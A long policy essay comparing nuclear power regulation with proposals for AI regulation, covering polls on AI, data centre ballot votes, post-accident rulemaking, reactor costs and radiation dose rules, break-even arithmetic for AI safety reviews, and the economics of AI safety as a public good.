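Public distrust sometimes made reactors safer. In the early 1970s, citizens' groups challenged licence after licence, arguing that emergency cooling systems might not work, until the commission agreed to hold the hearings that led to the limit on cladding temperature. Opponents were wrong about many other things, but without them, government engineers who doubted the systems might never have testified in public.

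### What people fear about AI

Slovic's hazards did not include AI, but it seems likely to score high on both of his factors. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), a national survey released on 30 September, found that 73 per cent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, which suggests dread. AI also seems unfamiliar, since developers admit that they do not fully understand their own models. Using AI does not seem to be improving people's opinion of it much. Quinnipiac found in March that people were using AI more while thinking worse of it, and Gallup (2026) found that young adults had cooled towards it most.

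Most people want rules for AI. In the September poll, 86 per cent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Thirty per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47 per cent wanted them to slow down. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes an AP-NORC poll from the same month in which 64 per cent, including a majority of Republicans, thought development was too fast. Large majorities in both parties wanted the government to keep AI under human control.

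The wording of the question matters, as it did in 1979. Almost anyone will agree to "independent safety standards" when nobody has said what they are or who will pay for them. People may also care more about other things. Protecting workers ranked alongside human control in the AP-NORC poll, and in a Quinnipiac poll in March, seven in ten Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. When Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52 per cent chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent chose AI agents acting on their own. Many experts also fear misuse, especially to make biological weapons, so the public's views are closer to theirs than they may appear.

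The votes on data centres are better evidence of what people will act on. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states approved 40 of 41 local measures to restrict data centre construction (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). Opposition in these places was already strong enough to get a measure on the ballot, so the results overstate national opposition. Still, Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports that 71 per cent of Americans oppose a data centre near them, compared with 53 per cent for a nuclear plant. Even after Chernobyl, opposition to a local reactor was only slightly higher than 71 per cent.

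Few of these opponents are thinking about rogue AI. When Gallup asked them to give their reasons in their own words, half mentioned the water, energy and other resources that data centres use. About a fifth mentioned the local quality of life, and about a fifth mentioned economic costs such as higher bills. Most of the remaining answers were about AI itself. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 72 per cent of opponents cited electricity costs, 64 per cent water and 41 per cent noise, according to The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less*.

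Politicians have noticed public opposition to data centres. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) describes how Democrats campaigned against them in Texas. James Talarico, who won a Senate seat, wants to end a tax exemption worth billions of dollars, and Gina Hinojosa, the governor-elect, had called for a temporary ban on building data centres. Their victories had many causes, so nobody can say how many votes the issue won them.

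Opponents who stopped a nuclear plant prevented any accident there, but a town that refuses a data centre doesn't prevent an AI model from doing harm, because a company can train the same model in another town and the model can do harm anywhere. Enough refusals might slow the growth of computing power and give safety researchers more time, but a politician can satisfy most of the voters who object to data centres with lower bills, quieter fans and cleaner power. Seven in ten people in ecoAmerica's survey wanted to require data centres to use clean energy. These measures wouldn't help a regulator find out whether a model deceives its testers.

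### Would a disaster bring good rules or bad ones?

Just Security's article warns that AI may have a "Chernobyl moment". One large disaster, such as a cyberattack on a power grid or an engineered disease, could turn the public against AI, and frightened legislators would then pass crude rules that hold back useful work and let China overtake the United States. The article therefore recommends light oversight now, with government experts who test models, a central system for reporting incidents and an emergency plan.

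The argument relies too heavily on the belief that accidents ruined nuclear power. It also depends on the assumption that rules written after a disaster will be bad, but the rules that followed nuclear accidents varied greatly in quality. The changes to training and instruments after Three Mile Island were specific and useful because investigators knew what had gone wrong. In 2012 the NRC responded to Fukushima by ordering American plants to prepare for a long loss of power and install better gauges in their fuel pools, but let the reactors keep running. Germany immediately shut down eight reactors, and Japan eventually shut down all of its own.

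Politics explains much of the difference, especially in Germany, but the regulators also mattered. The NRC had engineers who could work out what to fix, while Japan's regulator had lost the public's confidence. No US agency has authority over AI comparable to the NRC's over nuclear power, so after an AI disaster Congress might have to choose between doing nothing and banning a great deal. That is a good reason to create a regulator beforehand, whether one fears weak rules or excessive ones.

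Other people think governments will not act until there is a disaster, and there is some historical evidence for this. In 1937 a poisonous medicine killed more than a hundred Americans, and the next year Congress required companies to show that new drugs were safe before selling them. Five months after Chernobyl, governments agreed on a treaty about reporting nuclear accidents. Japan did not separate its nuclear regulator from the ministry that promoted the industry until after Fukushima.

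However, governments do not always need a disaster before they regulate. Congress required licences for civil reactors in 1954, before any existed. The European Union and California passed their AI laws without a catastrophe. A small accident can also be enough if it is alarming. The breach of Australia's Medicare portal hurt nobody, but within months of learning about it the government had promised an AI safety regulator. The breach was a signal in Slovic's sense, and it led to a more careful response than a massacre might have.

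Waiting for a disaster would be reckless with any high-hazard technology, and even an accident small enough to recover from might teach the wrong lesson. If investigators could not tell whether a model, its developer or a criminal was to blame, each side could blame whichever it already disliked. People could also get used to a long series of minor incidents and no longer think the next one was worth acting on.

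AI companies would struggle to calm the public after any accident. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74 per cent of Americans had little or no trust in the companies' leaders. Metropolitan Edison could not convince the public that it was telling the truth about its reactor, so people listened instead to Harold Denton, an NRC engineer whom President Carter had sent to the plant. An AI company would need someone like him, with access to its records and no stake in its reputation.

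## Did safety rules make nuclear power too expensive?

Giving AI a regulator like the NRC would make little sense if the NRC had done more harm than good. Critics such as Jack Devanney think it did. They argue that rules against tiny radiation risks made reactors so expensive that electricity companies burned coal instead, and that coal smoke killed far more people than the reactors would have. There is strong evidence that nuclear power is safer than coal, but it is less clear that safety rules caused most of the rise in reactor costs.

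### Deaths from nuclear power and from coal

Researchers usually compare the safety of energy sources by deaths per terawatt hour of electricity. A terawatt hour is a billion kilowatt hours, which a large reactor generates in about six weeks. The website Our World in Data gives about 24.6 deaths for coal and 2.8 for gas, mostly from air pollution, and 0.03 for nuclear power, including accidents. The coal figure comes from a 2007 study of European power stations, so it is too high for plants with the best modern filters and probably too low for dirty plants near crowded cities.

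The nuclear figure includes only a few hundred deaths from Chernobyl. Reactors have generated roughly 100,000 terawatt hours, so counting 27,000 deaths, one of the higher estimates, would raise the figure to about 0.3 deaths per terawatt hour, still some eighty times lower than coal. The extreme estimate of 985,000 deaths would raise it to about 10.

Lang (2017), in *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates*, estimated what the world lost when nuclear costs stopped falling and construction stalled. He calculated that reactors could have prevented up to 9.5 million deaths if they had kept spreading as fast as they did before the 1970s. This assumes customers would have wanted all the electricity, but growth in demand slowed sharply after the 1973 oil crisis.

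A smaller calculation supports the same objection without assuming a nuclear boom. According to *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025), a report for the British government, each reactor at Hinkley Point C, under construction in south-west England, should generate about 12 terawatt hours a year. If coal would otherwise supply that electricity, each year of delay leads to about 295 deaths. At the historical rate of one very large release of radiation per 10,000 reactor-years, a reactor has a 0.6 per cent chance of such a release over sixty years. If the release killed 27,000 people, the expected toll would be 162 deaths. A safety review that delayed the reactor by a year would therefore cause more deaths than it could prevent, even if it made the reactor perfectly safe.

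If gas supplies the electricity instead, a year's delay causes about 34 deaths, and the review would be worthwhile if it removed a fifth of the accident risk. The objection is therefore much stronger for the United States in the 1970s, when coal was the main alternative, than for Britain, which closed its last coal-fired power station in 2024.

These calculations assume that no accident will be much worse than Chernobyl, but past deaths can't establish that. The world's reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years without an accident that killed a million people. By the 3/n rule, the chance of one could still be as high as one in 6,700 per reactor-year. An average reactor generates about six terawatt hours a year, so accidents at that rate would kill about 25 people per terawatt hour, the same as coal. Nobody has good reason to think reactors are that dangerous. Chernobyl's core burned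 in the open for days, and it is hard to see how a reactor could do a hundred times more harm. But this argument depends on knowing what is inside a reactor, and nobody knows of a similar physical limit on the harm AI could do.

### How radiation rules tighten

Regulators estimate the harm from radiation with the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that harm is proportional to dose, however small. They measure dose in sieverts, or in millisieverts (thousandths of a sievert):

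Added chance of dying from cancer ≈ 0.05 × dose in sieverts

One millisievert therefore adds about 0.005 per cent. People in Britain receive an average of 2.7 millisieverts a year, almost all from natural sources and medical procedures. The law limits what other activities may add to 1 millisievert a year for a member of the public.

A rule known as ALARA requires operators to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable", even when they are already below the legal limit. If doses below some threshold were harmless, operators could stop there. Under the linear model, however, any reduction brings some benefit, so the only reason to stop is cost.

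Cost can work well as a limit on safety measures. British government departments value preventing a death at a little over £2 million, which makes avoiding one millisievert of radiation worth about £100. A £5,000 shield that spares a group of workers a total of 10 millisieverts brings £1,000 of benefit, so a simple comparison of cost and benefit would reject it. But British law requires a safety measure unless its cost is "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit, and does not define the phrase. An inspector could therefore ask for the shield, and the operator might find that installing it costs less than disputing the request.

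"Reasonable" also tends to mean whatever the best plants already do, so good performance by existing plants can make the rules stricter for everyone. In 2006 the British regulator lowered its dose targets because average doses in the industry had fallen, although it said estimates of the risk "did not change significantly".

Fingleton gives an example from the review of a Japanese reactor design. Some inspectors objected to how high its crane would lift used fuel, because Sizewell B, a British plant of a different type, had a limit of 30 centimetres. One alternative they proposed would have needed a 230-metre ramp. The regulator accepted the original design after the company had spent a lot of time and money answering the objection.

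Fingleton objects mainly to a benchmark of 0.02 millisieverts a year for people living near a nuclear site. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), Britain's nuclear regulator, got it by dividing a one-in-a-million yearly risk of death by the 0.05 in the formula. A passenger receives four times as much on one transatlantic flight. Inspectors don't have to press for improvements once doses are below the benchmark. Its defenders say it is only guidance, but Fingleton replies that companies and inspectors treat it as a target.

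The comparison with a flight proves little by itself, since passengers choose to fly. A better test is how many lives the benchmark could save. If 10,000 people living near a plant each received the full 0.02 millisieverts every year, the linear model predicts one extra death per century. Spending tens of millions of pounds to reduce that dose further would be hard to justify even if the model is right.

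### Do very small doses cause cancer?

The evidence is good at high doses. Researchers have followed survivors of the Hiroshima and Nagasaki bombings since 1950 and found that cancers rise roughly in proportion to dose. Below about 100 millisieverts any effect is hard to detect, because about a quarter of people in rich countries die of cancer anyway. To have an 80 per cent chance of finding the increase that the model predicts, a study comparing exposed people with similar unexposed people would need about 120,000 people in each group at a dose of 100 millisieverts, 12 million at 10, and more than a billion at 1.

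Critics of the model point out that cells repair damaged DNA, so a dose spread over years may do less harm than the same dose received in a second. In parts of Kerala in India, where the sand is naturally radioactive, a study of about 70,000 residents found no increase in cancer with dose. Supporters answer that repair sometimes fails and that one damaged cell may be enough to start a cancer. In 2023 David Richardson and colleagues reported on about 310,000 nuclear workers in France, Britain and the United States. Deaths from solid cancers rose with dose, even among workers who had received less than 100 millisieverts in total. Studies like this can't fully rule out other causes, such as smoking, but the result is hard to reconcile with a threshold near 100 millisieverts.

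The linear model is therefore a reasonable guess for a regulator, though nobody has confirmed it for doses as small as 0.02 millisieverts. The international commission that recommends it warns against multiplying tiny doses by large populations to predict deaths. In 2021 the NRC rejected petitions to abandon the model, and in May 2025 the president ordered the agency to reconsider it.

Even if radiation were proven harmless below some threshold dose, reactors would still need most of their safety equipment, because containment buildings and emergency cooling protect people from accidents that could expose them to very large doses. The savings would come mainly from shielding, routine work, waste and cleaning up slightly contaminated land.

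### What made American reactors so expensive?

Studies of nuclear costs often use the overnight cost, which is what a plant would cost if its owner could build it in one night and pay no interest. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) collected this figure for 349 reactors in seven countries, 58 per cent of all those built worldwide. Earlier studies had mostly covered the United States and France. American costs rose steeply, French costs rose less, and South Korean costs fell by one or two per cent a year. The study concluded that nuclear technology has no built-in tendency to become more expensive. Two of its three authors worked for a group that supports nuclear power (Breakthrough Institute, *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*).

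US reactors under construction at the time of the Three Mile Island accident did worst on construction time and cost. A chart in *Can America Build Nuclear Again*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, shows that they took as long as 13 to 17 years to build and cost up to nearly $11,000 per kilowatt of capacity in 2010 dollars.

Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, criticised the study for leaving out interest, which can be a large part of the cost of a slow project. If a company spends $5 billion evenly over five years at 8 per cent interest, it owes about $6 billion when the plant opens. If it spreads the same spending over fifteen years, it owes more than $9 billion. For France, they wrote, the study used a total of €73 billion, but the full cost with interest was €106 billion. The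 South Korean figures came from the country's nuclear utility, and no independent body had audited them. South Korea was also the only one of the seven countries where costs appeared to fall in the modern era.

Koomey and his colleagues are right that one unaudited success is weak evidence that reactors can become cheaper. But their point about interest does less to weaken the case against regulation, because rules that delay a project also increase the interest on it. They agree that Three Mile Island led to rules that raised costs, but add that 40 per cent of American cancellations came before the accident.

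*Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) examines why American plants became more expensive. In three of the four most common American designs, the first plant was the cheapest, although engineers expect later plants of a design to cost less. The paper also splits the cost of one standard design into 61 items. Between 1976 and 1987, 72 per cent of the increase came from indirect costs, such as engineering services, supervision and temporary buildings, rather than from the reactor and its parts.

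Some of those indirect costs came from safety rules. The causes listed in a government database were new regulations, designs that kept changing to meet them, rework, and low morale. But interviews with workers found that skilled tradespeople were unproductive for 75 per cent of their scheduled hours, largely because crews were in each other's way or lacked tools and materials, and regulators do not usually cause tool shortages.

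The containment building was the only part of the plant for which Eash-Gates and colleagues could estimate how much of the cost increase was due to safety rules. Its cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. They attributed about 30 per cent of the rise to safety checks and paperwork that slowed the work, another 30 per cent to research and redesign, and most of the rest to declining performance on site.

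The 30 per cent for safety checks is a low estimate of what safety cost, because the redesign also had safety goals. The newer building can cool itself without pumps or operators, which is partly why its steel shell is five times as thick. The figure also cannot be applied to a whole plant, since the direct cost of the containment was only three or four per cent of the total in 1976 and 1987. Safety rules clearly made American reactors more expensive, but so did bad management, and nobody has measured exactly how much each added.

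### Why France and South Korea did better

France had one state electricity company, which ordered long series of nearly identical reactors from one manufacturer. American reactors belonged to dozens of companies, many of which built only one or two and changed the design each time. South Korea, like France, had one main customer and kept its engineers and suppliers working from one project to the next.

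The content of the rules explains less of the difference in cost than one might expect. South Korea based many of its nuclear rules on American ones, and in 2019 the NRC certified a version of the reactor that South Korean companies were building at home. The same basic design could therefore satisfy the American regulator and still be fairly cheap to build elsewhere. American rules raised costs most when they changed during construction, because crews had to tear out finished work.

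Both countries' success later faltered. After a long break from building reactors, France started Flamanville 3 in 2007 with a budget of €3.3 billion. It connected the reactor to the grid in 2024, twelve years late and at about four times the budget. South Korea discovered in 2012 and 2013 that suppliers had forged safety certificates for thousands of parts, and had to shut several reactors to replace the parts. Skipped safety checks may explain some of South Korea's low costs.

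### Britain's attempt to loosen the rules

Fingleton, an economist who used to run Britain's competition authority, led the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, which published 47 recommendations in November 2025. It called Britain the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear projects. It blamed this on cautious regulators, indecisive ministers and near-monopoly companies with little reason to control costs. It wanted ministers to define how much risk is tolerable and a new commission to settle disputes when several regulators are involved in one project.

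Some of the costs had nothing to do with radiation. Three measures to protect fish at Hinkley Point C will cost more than $926 million (Carbonez 2026, *Britain Rethinks Its Nature Protections to Unlock Nuclear Development*). One of them, a network of underwater loudspeakers, is expected to save fewer than one salmon a year, along with 18 allis shad and a few hundred other fish. The taskforce proposes letting developers pay into a nature fund instead.

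The UK government accepted the recommendations in principle and promised in March 2026 to carry them out by the end of 2027. Its *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) keeps the linear no-threshold model and the legal dose limits but calls the 0.02-millisievert benchmark "overly conservative". The government also promises a law that would let the ONR consider economic growth, climate and national security. This would bring the ONR closer to a dual mandate, although ministers could consider those benefits themselves when they set the limits.

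Progress by autumn was uneven. Wangmo (2026) reports in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* that a think tank found significant progress on only 10 of the 47 recommendations, and that the new definitions of risk were more than 90 days late. The ONR had moved faster on changes it could make alone. It had revised its guidance to help companies write clearer and more proportionate safety cases, and had formed a group to coordinate regulators, according to World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026). The ONR expects to publish revised principles for judging safety cases in December, according to nuclear-news' *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026). Bradstock (2026) writes in *UK Races to Rewrite Nuclear Rules by 2027* that the government also wants to assess new reactor designs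 within two years.

Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone of the University of Sussex reject the whole programme in Policy Brief's *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026). They argue that it rests on assumption, plays down safety risks and never compares nuclear power with cheaper, faster alternatives. They suspect it is partly meant to sustain the industry that builds Britain's nuclear submarines. The taskforce did take the government's commitment to nuclear power as given, so it could not show that Britain should build reactors rather than wind farms. To protect its sources, it also did not cite the evidence behind its case studies, so outsiders cannot easily check them.

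But Stirling and Johnstone's objections do not show that the dose benchmark saves lives or that the loudspeakers are worth the money. A greater danger is that a campaign against excessive caution will also discourage justified caution. According to nuclear-news' *Nuclear regulator says sector safe and secure but calls for stronger leadership* (2026), the ONR said in October 2026 that the industry was safe but reported safety shortfalls at Sellafield, Britain's main nuclear waste site, and kept the Hartlepool power station under closer supervision. Inspectors need to know that ministers will not treat them as obstacles for raising such problems.

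### Would an AI regulator cost more lives than it saved?

Opponents of an NRC for AI, such as the independent agency Ro Khanna has proposed, make a similar argument about delay. They say AI might speed up medical research, so holding it back could lead to more deaths. They add that Chinese companies would take the lead while American ones waited for permission. Supporters reply that AI could do far more damage than a reactor, and that nobody could reverse the worst of it.

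A break-even calculation shows what they disagree about. Let D be the number of people who die because a safety review delays useful AI, L the number a catastrophe would kill, and Δp the amount by which the review lowers the chance of that catastrophe. The review saves lives on balance if:

Δp × L > D

About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, for illustration, that advanced AI would prevent one in a hundred of those deaths and that the review delays it by six months. D is then 300,000.

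| Deaths in the catastrophe (L) | How much the review must lower its chance |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 30 percentage points |
| 100 million | 0.3 percentage points |
| 8 billion (everyone) | 0.004 percentage points, or 1 in 27,000 |

The assumed size of the catastrophe matters most, because it changes the figures on the right by a factor of 8,000. Making AI's benefits ten times larger or smaller would change them by only a factor of ten. Someone who thinks the worst AI disaster would resemble a severe industrial accident should therefore reject a six-month review, while someone who takes human extinction seriously should accept it even if it helps only a little.

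Supporters of regulation risk the same problem that the linear model and ALARA create. If L is enormous, any imaginable reduction in risk seems to justify any delay, and the rules can tighten forever. A regulator can avoid this only by asking for evidence that a particular test or safeguard lowers the risk. If it does not, Δp is zero and the delay is pure loss, however terrible the catastrophe would be.

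Competition with China also affects Δp. Suppose that the leading American developer has a one per cent chance of causing a catastrophe without a review, and that a review halves it. A Chinese rival is less careful and would have a three per cent chance if it took the lead. If the delay gives the rival a 10 per cent chance of overtaking, the total risk is 0.75 per cent (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3), so the review still helps. At 20 per cent, the total risk is back to one per cent and the review has no benefit. A review much shorter than the American lead is therefore fairly safe to impose, but one as slow as Vogtle's licensing, which took almost four years, could do more harm than good. If the rival is as careful as a reviewed American company, losing the lead does not increase the risk of catastrophe.

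The nuclear industry offers limited support for the fear that safety rules will make the United States fall behind China. China is building nearly half of the reactors under construction in the world, far more than the United States, but it also licenses and inspects its reactors. Its advantages include steady orders, experienced crews and cheap state finance.

Irreversibility strengthens the case for a review, though less than supporters suggest. A government can shorten a review that proves too slow, but nobody can recall a dangerous model once its weights are public. Delay can also cause irreversible harm, however. People die waiting for medicines, and losing the race to superintelligence could be irreversible if, as some who want to race believe, the first country to build it would keep its lead permanently.

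A regulator could reduce the harm from delay without giving up much safety. If it published its tests before a company began training and checked the model as training went on, the company would rarely have to redo finished work, as American reactor builders did at great expense. Cutting the delay from six months to six weeks would reduce D in the example from 300,000 deaths to about 70,000 and leave a rival much less time to catch up.

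## Should high-consequence technologies be treated as public goods?

A safety review that delays a new AI model costs the developer money, but most of the people the review protects are neither the developer's employees nor its customers. Economists call this kind of protection a public good, and markets supply too little of it. Some people go further and say that a technology as dangerous as nuclear power or advanced AI should itself be a public good. They may mean that the public should own it or that everyone should share its benefits, but either claim needs an argument beyond the undersupply of safety.

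### What counts as a public good

A public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that its supplier cannot stop anyone from using. The economist Scott Barrett gives star-gazing as an example in his chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). One person's view of a meteor shower does not reduce another's, and if most of a town dims its lights, even the residents who refused to dim theirs will see more stars.

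Electricity is not a public good. A kilowatt hour that heats one house cannot heat another, and the company can cut off a customer who does not pay. Access to an AI model through an account is not a public good either, because the developer can close the account, and each request occupies chips that cannot serve anyone else at that moment. But published weights are a public good in the economic sense, even if people use them to do harm, because anyone can copy the file without using it up and nobody can take it back.

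Protection from catastrophe is also a public good. If Soviet engineers had modified Chernobyl's control rods when they found the flaw in 1983, sheep farmers in Wales would have benefited without paying, and nobody could have kept the benefit from them. The table uses the four categories from *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel et al., 2025).

| Good | Does one person's use leave less for others? | Can the supplier shut people out? | Category |
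|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity from a reactor | Yes | Yes | Private good |
| An AI model behind a paid account | Yes, when the chips are busy | Yes | Private good |
| A satellite network | No | Yes | Club good |
| Fish in the open ocean | Yes | No | Common good |
| Published model weights | No | No | Public good |
| Protection from fallout or a rogue model | No | No | Public good |

People often use the term more loosely. Blomquist and colleagues describe international statements that apply it to methods for making AI safe, to scientific knowledge about AI, and to the infrastructure that poorer countries need to develop AI. One of their tables includes "AI systems serving the interests of humanity". This usage is too broad to be useful, for a reason the philosopher Jonathan Anomaly gave in a review of Barrett's later book, *Why Cooperate?* Barrett had argued that protecting human rights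 is a global public good because violations distress people everywhere. Anomaly replied that covering up a massacre would then be as good as preventing it, and possibly cheaper. He thought the term should apply only to outcomes that everyone can recognise as beneficial, whatever their moral views. Avoiding a meltdown is such an outcome, but people disagree about which AI systems serve humanity.

### Why markets supply too little safety

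Because everyone shares the benefit of a developer's precautions, each developer has a reason to free-ride, or leave precautions to the others. A government can tax people to pay for protection, or forbid dangerous work without a licence. No authority can do either to governments, as Barrett points out, so protection that crosses borders depends on countries choosing to contribute.

The severity of the problem depends on how the contributions combine. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, compared three ways, and Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, illustrates them with the walls of a city. Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be the efforts of three builders and S the city's safety:

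Total effort: S = x₁ + x₂ + x₃

Best shot: S = the largest of x₁, x₂ and x₃

Weakest link: S = the smallest of x₁, x₂ and x₃

In the total-effort case, builders work on one wall whose strength depends on their combined work. In the best-shot case, each builder puts up a separate wall around the city, and only the highest wall matters for the city's protection. In the weakest-link case, each builds one section of the same wall, and attackers climb over the lowest section.

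Cutting greenhouse gases depends on total effort, because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it comes from. The polio vaccines were best-shot goods. An American charity paid for the research, and people around the world now use the vaccines. Eradicating smallpox was a weakest-link good, because one country where the disease survived could have reinfected the rest. According to figures Barrett cites, eradication cost about $100 million more than controlling the disease and has saved the world about $1.35 billion a year. The campaign still nearly failed for lack of money.

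Suppose three AI developers can remove a danger by spending a total of $30 million, and removing it is worth $12 million to each. Together they would gain $36 million, so the spending is worthwhile for the group. But whether any of them spends the money depends on how their efforts combine.

| Type of good | What removes the danger | What one developer gains or loses by paying |
|---|---|---|
| Total effort | Each $10 million removes a third of it | Loses $6 million, whatever the others do |
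| Best shot | One project costing $30 million | Loses $18 million if it pays alone |
| Weakest link | $10 million from every developer | Gains $2 million if both others pay, loses $10 million if either does not |

In the total-effort case, a developer that spends $10 million receives only $4 million of the benefit, and the other two receive the rest. Each therefore prefers not to pay, although all three would be better off if they all did. In the best-shot case, no developer will pay for the project alone, but the three could share the cost. The weakest-link case is the most hopeful, because a developer that trusts the others to pay will want to pay too.

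Hirshleifer reached the same general conclusion, that free-riding does the least damage with weakest-link goods and the most with best-shot goods. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*. They had people play games with both kinds of good and with summation goods, where everyone's contributions add up, and the players' behaviour fitted the theory.

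Weakest-link goods have a different problem, because one reluctant developer can stop everyone from benefiting. If the third developer thinks the danger is exaggerated and values its removal at only $8 million, it will not spend $10 million, and whatever the others spend will be wasted. The other two could solve this by paying it $1.5 million each, which would leave all three slightly better off. Governments did something similar in 1990 to protect the ozone layer. They paid developing countries the extra cost of giving up ozone-destroying chemicals, and restricted trade with countries that stayed out of the agreement.

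Adding developers also makes it more likely that at least one will be careless. If each has a one-in-ten chance of being careless, the chance that at least one is careless is 27 per cent with three developers and 65 per cent with ten. Varian shows that if the cost of taking care varies from person to person, adding people makes a total-effort system more reliable but a weakest-link system less reliable.

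### Which type is AI safety?

Research on AI safety is mostly a best-shot good. If one laboratory found a reliable way to tell whether a model was deceiving its testers, every developer could use it. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) argues that such research is likely to be underfunded for this reason, and proposes an international Safety Project with its own computing power and engineers, and with access to companies' models.

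Sharing the results of AI safety research may be harder than sharing a vaccine. Blomquist and colleagues describe a "safety-capability paradox", in which work that makes models safer also makes them more powerful. For example, a better understanding of how a model works could help a rival build a stronger one. Hatz describes a similar difficulty in Jeffrey Ding's research on American attempts to share nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Simple ideas were easier to pass on, but complex devices required engineers to work together closely, which could expose secrets on both sides. Blomquist and colleagues think that testing methods, monitoring tools and incident response plans can be separated from more sensitive research, so governments could share these first.

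Careful operation is closer to a weakest-link good. Suppose two careful developers each have a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and a careless one has a 2 per cent chance. The total risk is about 2.2 per cent. Halving the careless developer's risk would reduce the total to 1.2 per cent, while eliminating the risk from both careful developers would reduce it only to 2 per cent. This applies only to developers whose models are capable enough to cause a catastrophe, so a careless company with a weak model matters much less.

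More research does not help if developers ignore it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them. This suggests that inspectors who check whether test environments are sealed may currently prevent more harm than another research laboratory would.

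Liability law could supply some of the incentive, but the type of good affects which rule works. Under strict liability, a company pays for harm even if it was careful. Varian shows that strict liability is generally not enough for a weakest-link good, because a company that expects full compensation from others has less reason to be careful. A negligence rule, under which companies pay only if they fall below a set standard, gives all of them a reason to meet it. His argument concerns companies that can harm one another. Strict liability towards the public does not have this drawback, because members of the public cannot make a model safer.

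Restraint, such as delaying a dangerous model, is harder to achieve. Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* covers mutual restraint in its own chapter, separate from the three types of contribution. As in the total-effort example, each developer loses by holding back, whatever its rivals do, but all may gain if they hold back together. According to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models within about a week of first calling on the industry to "pace the frontier". They may still have been sincere, since each might slow down if it could be sure the other would. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a review of research on AI safety and ethics, found broad agreement that competition undermines precautions. The main disagreement was over whether anyone could make cooperation credible and enforce it.

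### Does public ownership make a technology safer?

Markets supply too little safety, which is one argument against letting private companies own dangerous technologies. The United States began its nuclear programme under public ownership. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the government sole ownership of fissionable material and of nearly all the plants that could produce it, and prohibited patents on inventions useful only for making such material or nuclear weapons. Companies such as General Electric ran the plants under contract. In 1954 Congress let companies own reactors under licence, partly because it wanted private money to help develop nuclear power. They still had to lease their fuel from the government until a 1964 law let them own it.

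Public ownership let the government control who could use nuclear material, but it did not ensure that the government handled the material safely. In December 1949, operators at Hanford, a government plutonium plant in Washington state, deliberately released radioactive iodine to test methods of detecting Soviet plutonium production. They released several hundred times as much of it as the Three Mile Island accident did thirty years later. People living downwind did not learn of the release until 1986. No outside regulator could object, because the Atomic Energy Commission both owned the plant and set its safety rules.

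Britain had a similar problem. After a fire in a state-owned reactor at Windscale in 1957, the prime minister, Harold Macmillan, withheld the full inquiry report, which stayed secret until 1988. In 1959 Parliament required nuclear operators to get a licence, but exempted the Atomic Energy Authority, which ran Windscale.

The best case for state ownership is France, whose state electricity company, EDF, has run dozens of reactors for decades without a large release of radiation. But in December 1999 a storm pushed water over the dykes at Blayais, near Bordeaux, and flooded rooms that contained safety equipment. EDF had already decided to raise the dykes but had postponed the work. The reactors stayed cool, and EDF then improved flood protection at its other plants. TEPCO, a private company, later made much the same mistake at Fukushima Daiichi, with far worse results. Chernobyl was state-run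 and Three Mile Island was private, so the three most famous accidents do not show that either kind of owner is safer.

A better test comes from the United States, where companies bought about half of the country's reactors after states began opening electricity markets to competition in the 1990s. Some officials feared that the new owners would neglect safety to increase profits. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014), the economist Catherine Hausman compared how measures such as unplanned shutdowns and workers' radiation doses changed at the plants that were sold and, over the same period, at plants that were not. Safety did not get worse after the sales, and by some measures it improved.

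Most of the sellers in her study were already private companies, so it is not good evidence that private owners are safer than public ones, though it is sometimes taken to show this. The sellers had regional monopolies, and state officials set their prices. The new owners earned money only when they sold electricity in a competitive market, so every unplanned shutdown cost them revenue. This gives an owner a good reason to prevent common faults, but much less reason to prepare for a flood that may never come. No plant in the study had a meltdown, so the study cannot show whether the new owners were better or worse at preventing one. The NRC also supervised the plants before and after the sales, so the study cannot show what profit-seeking owners would do without a regulator.

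The Tennessee Valley Authority, a power company owned by the US government, shows that a state can own reactors and still submit to outside inspection. In its case, independent regulation made more difference than who owned the reactors. It needs licences from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) like any other operator. In 1985 it shut down all five of its working reactors because of safety problems, and it could not restart them until the NRC was satisfied. One stayed closed until 2007.

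### The plan for an international owner

In 1946 some American officials wanted to put the most dangerous parts of nuclear technology under international ownership. Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, chaired the committee responsible for the plan. David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, led the group that drafted it, which included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer.

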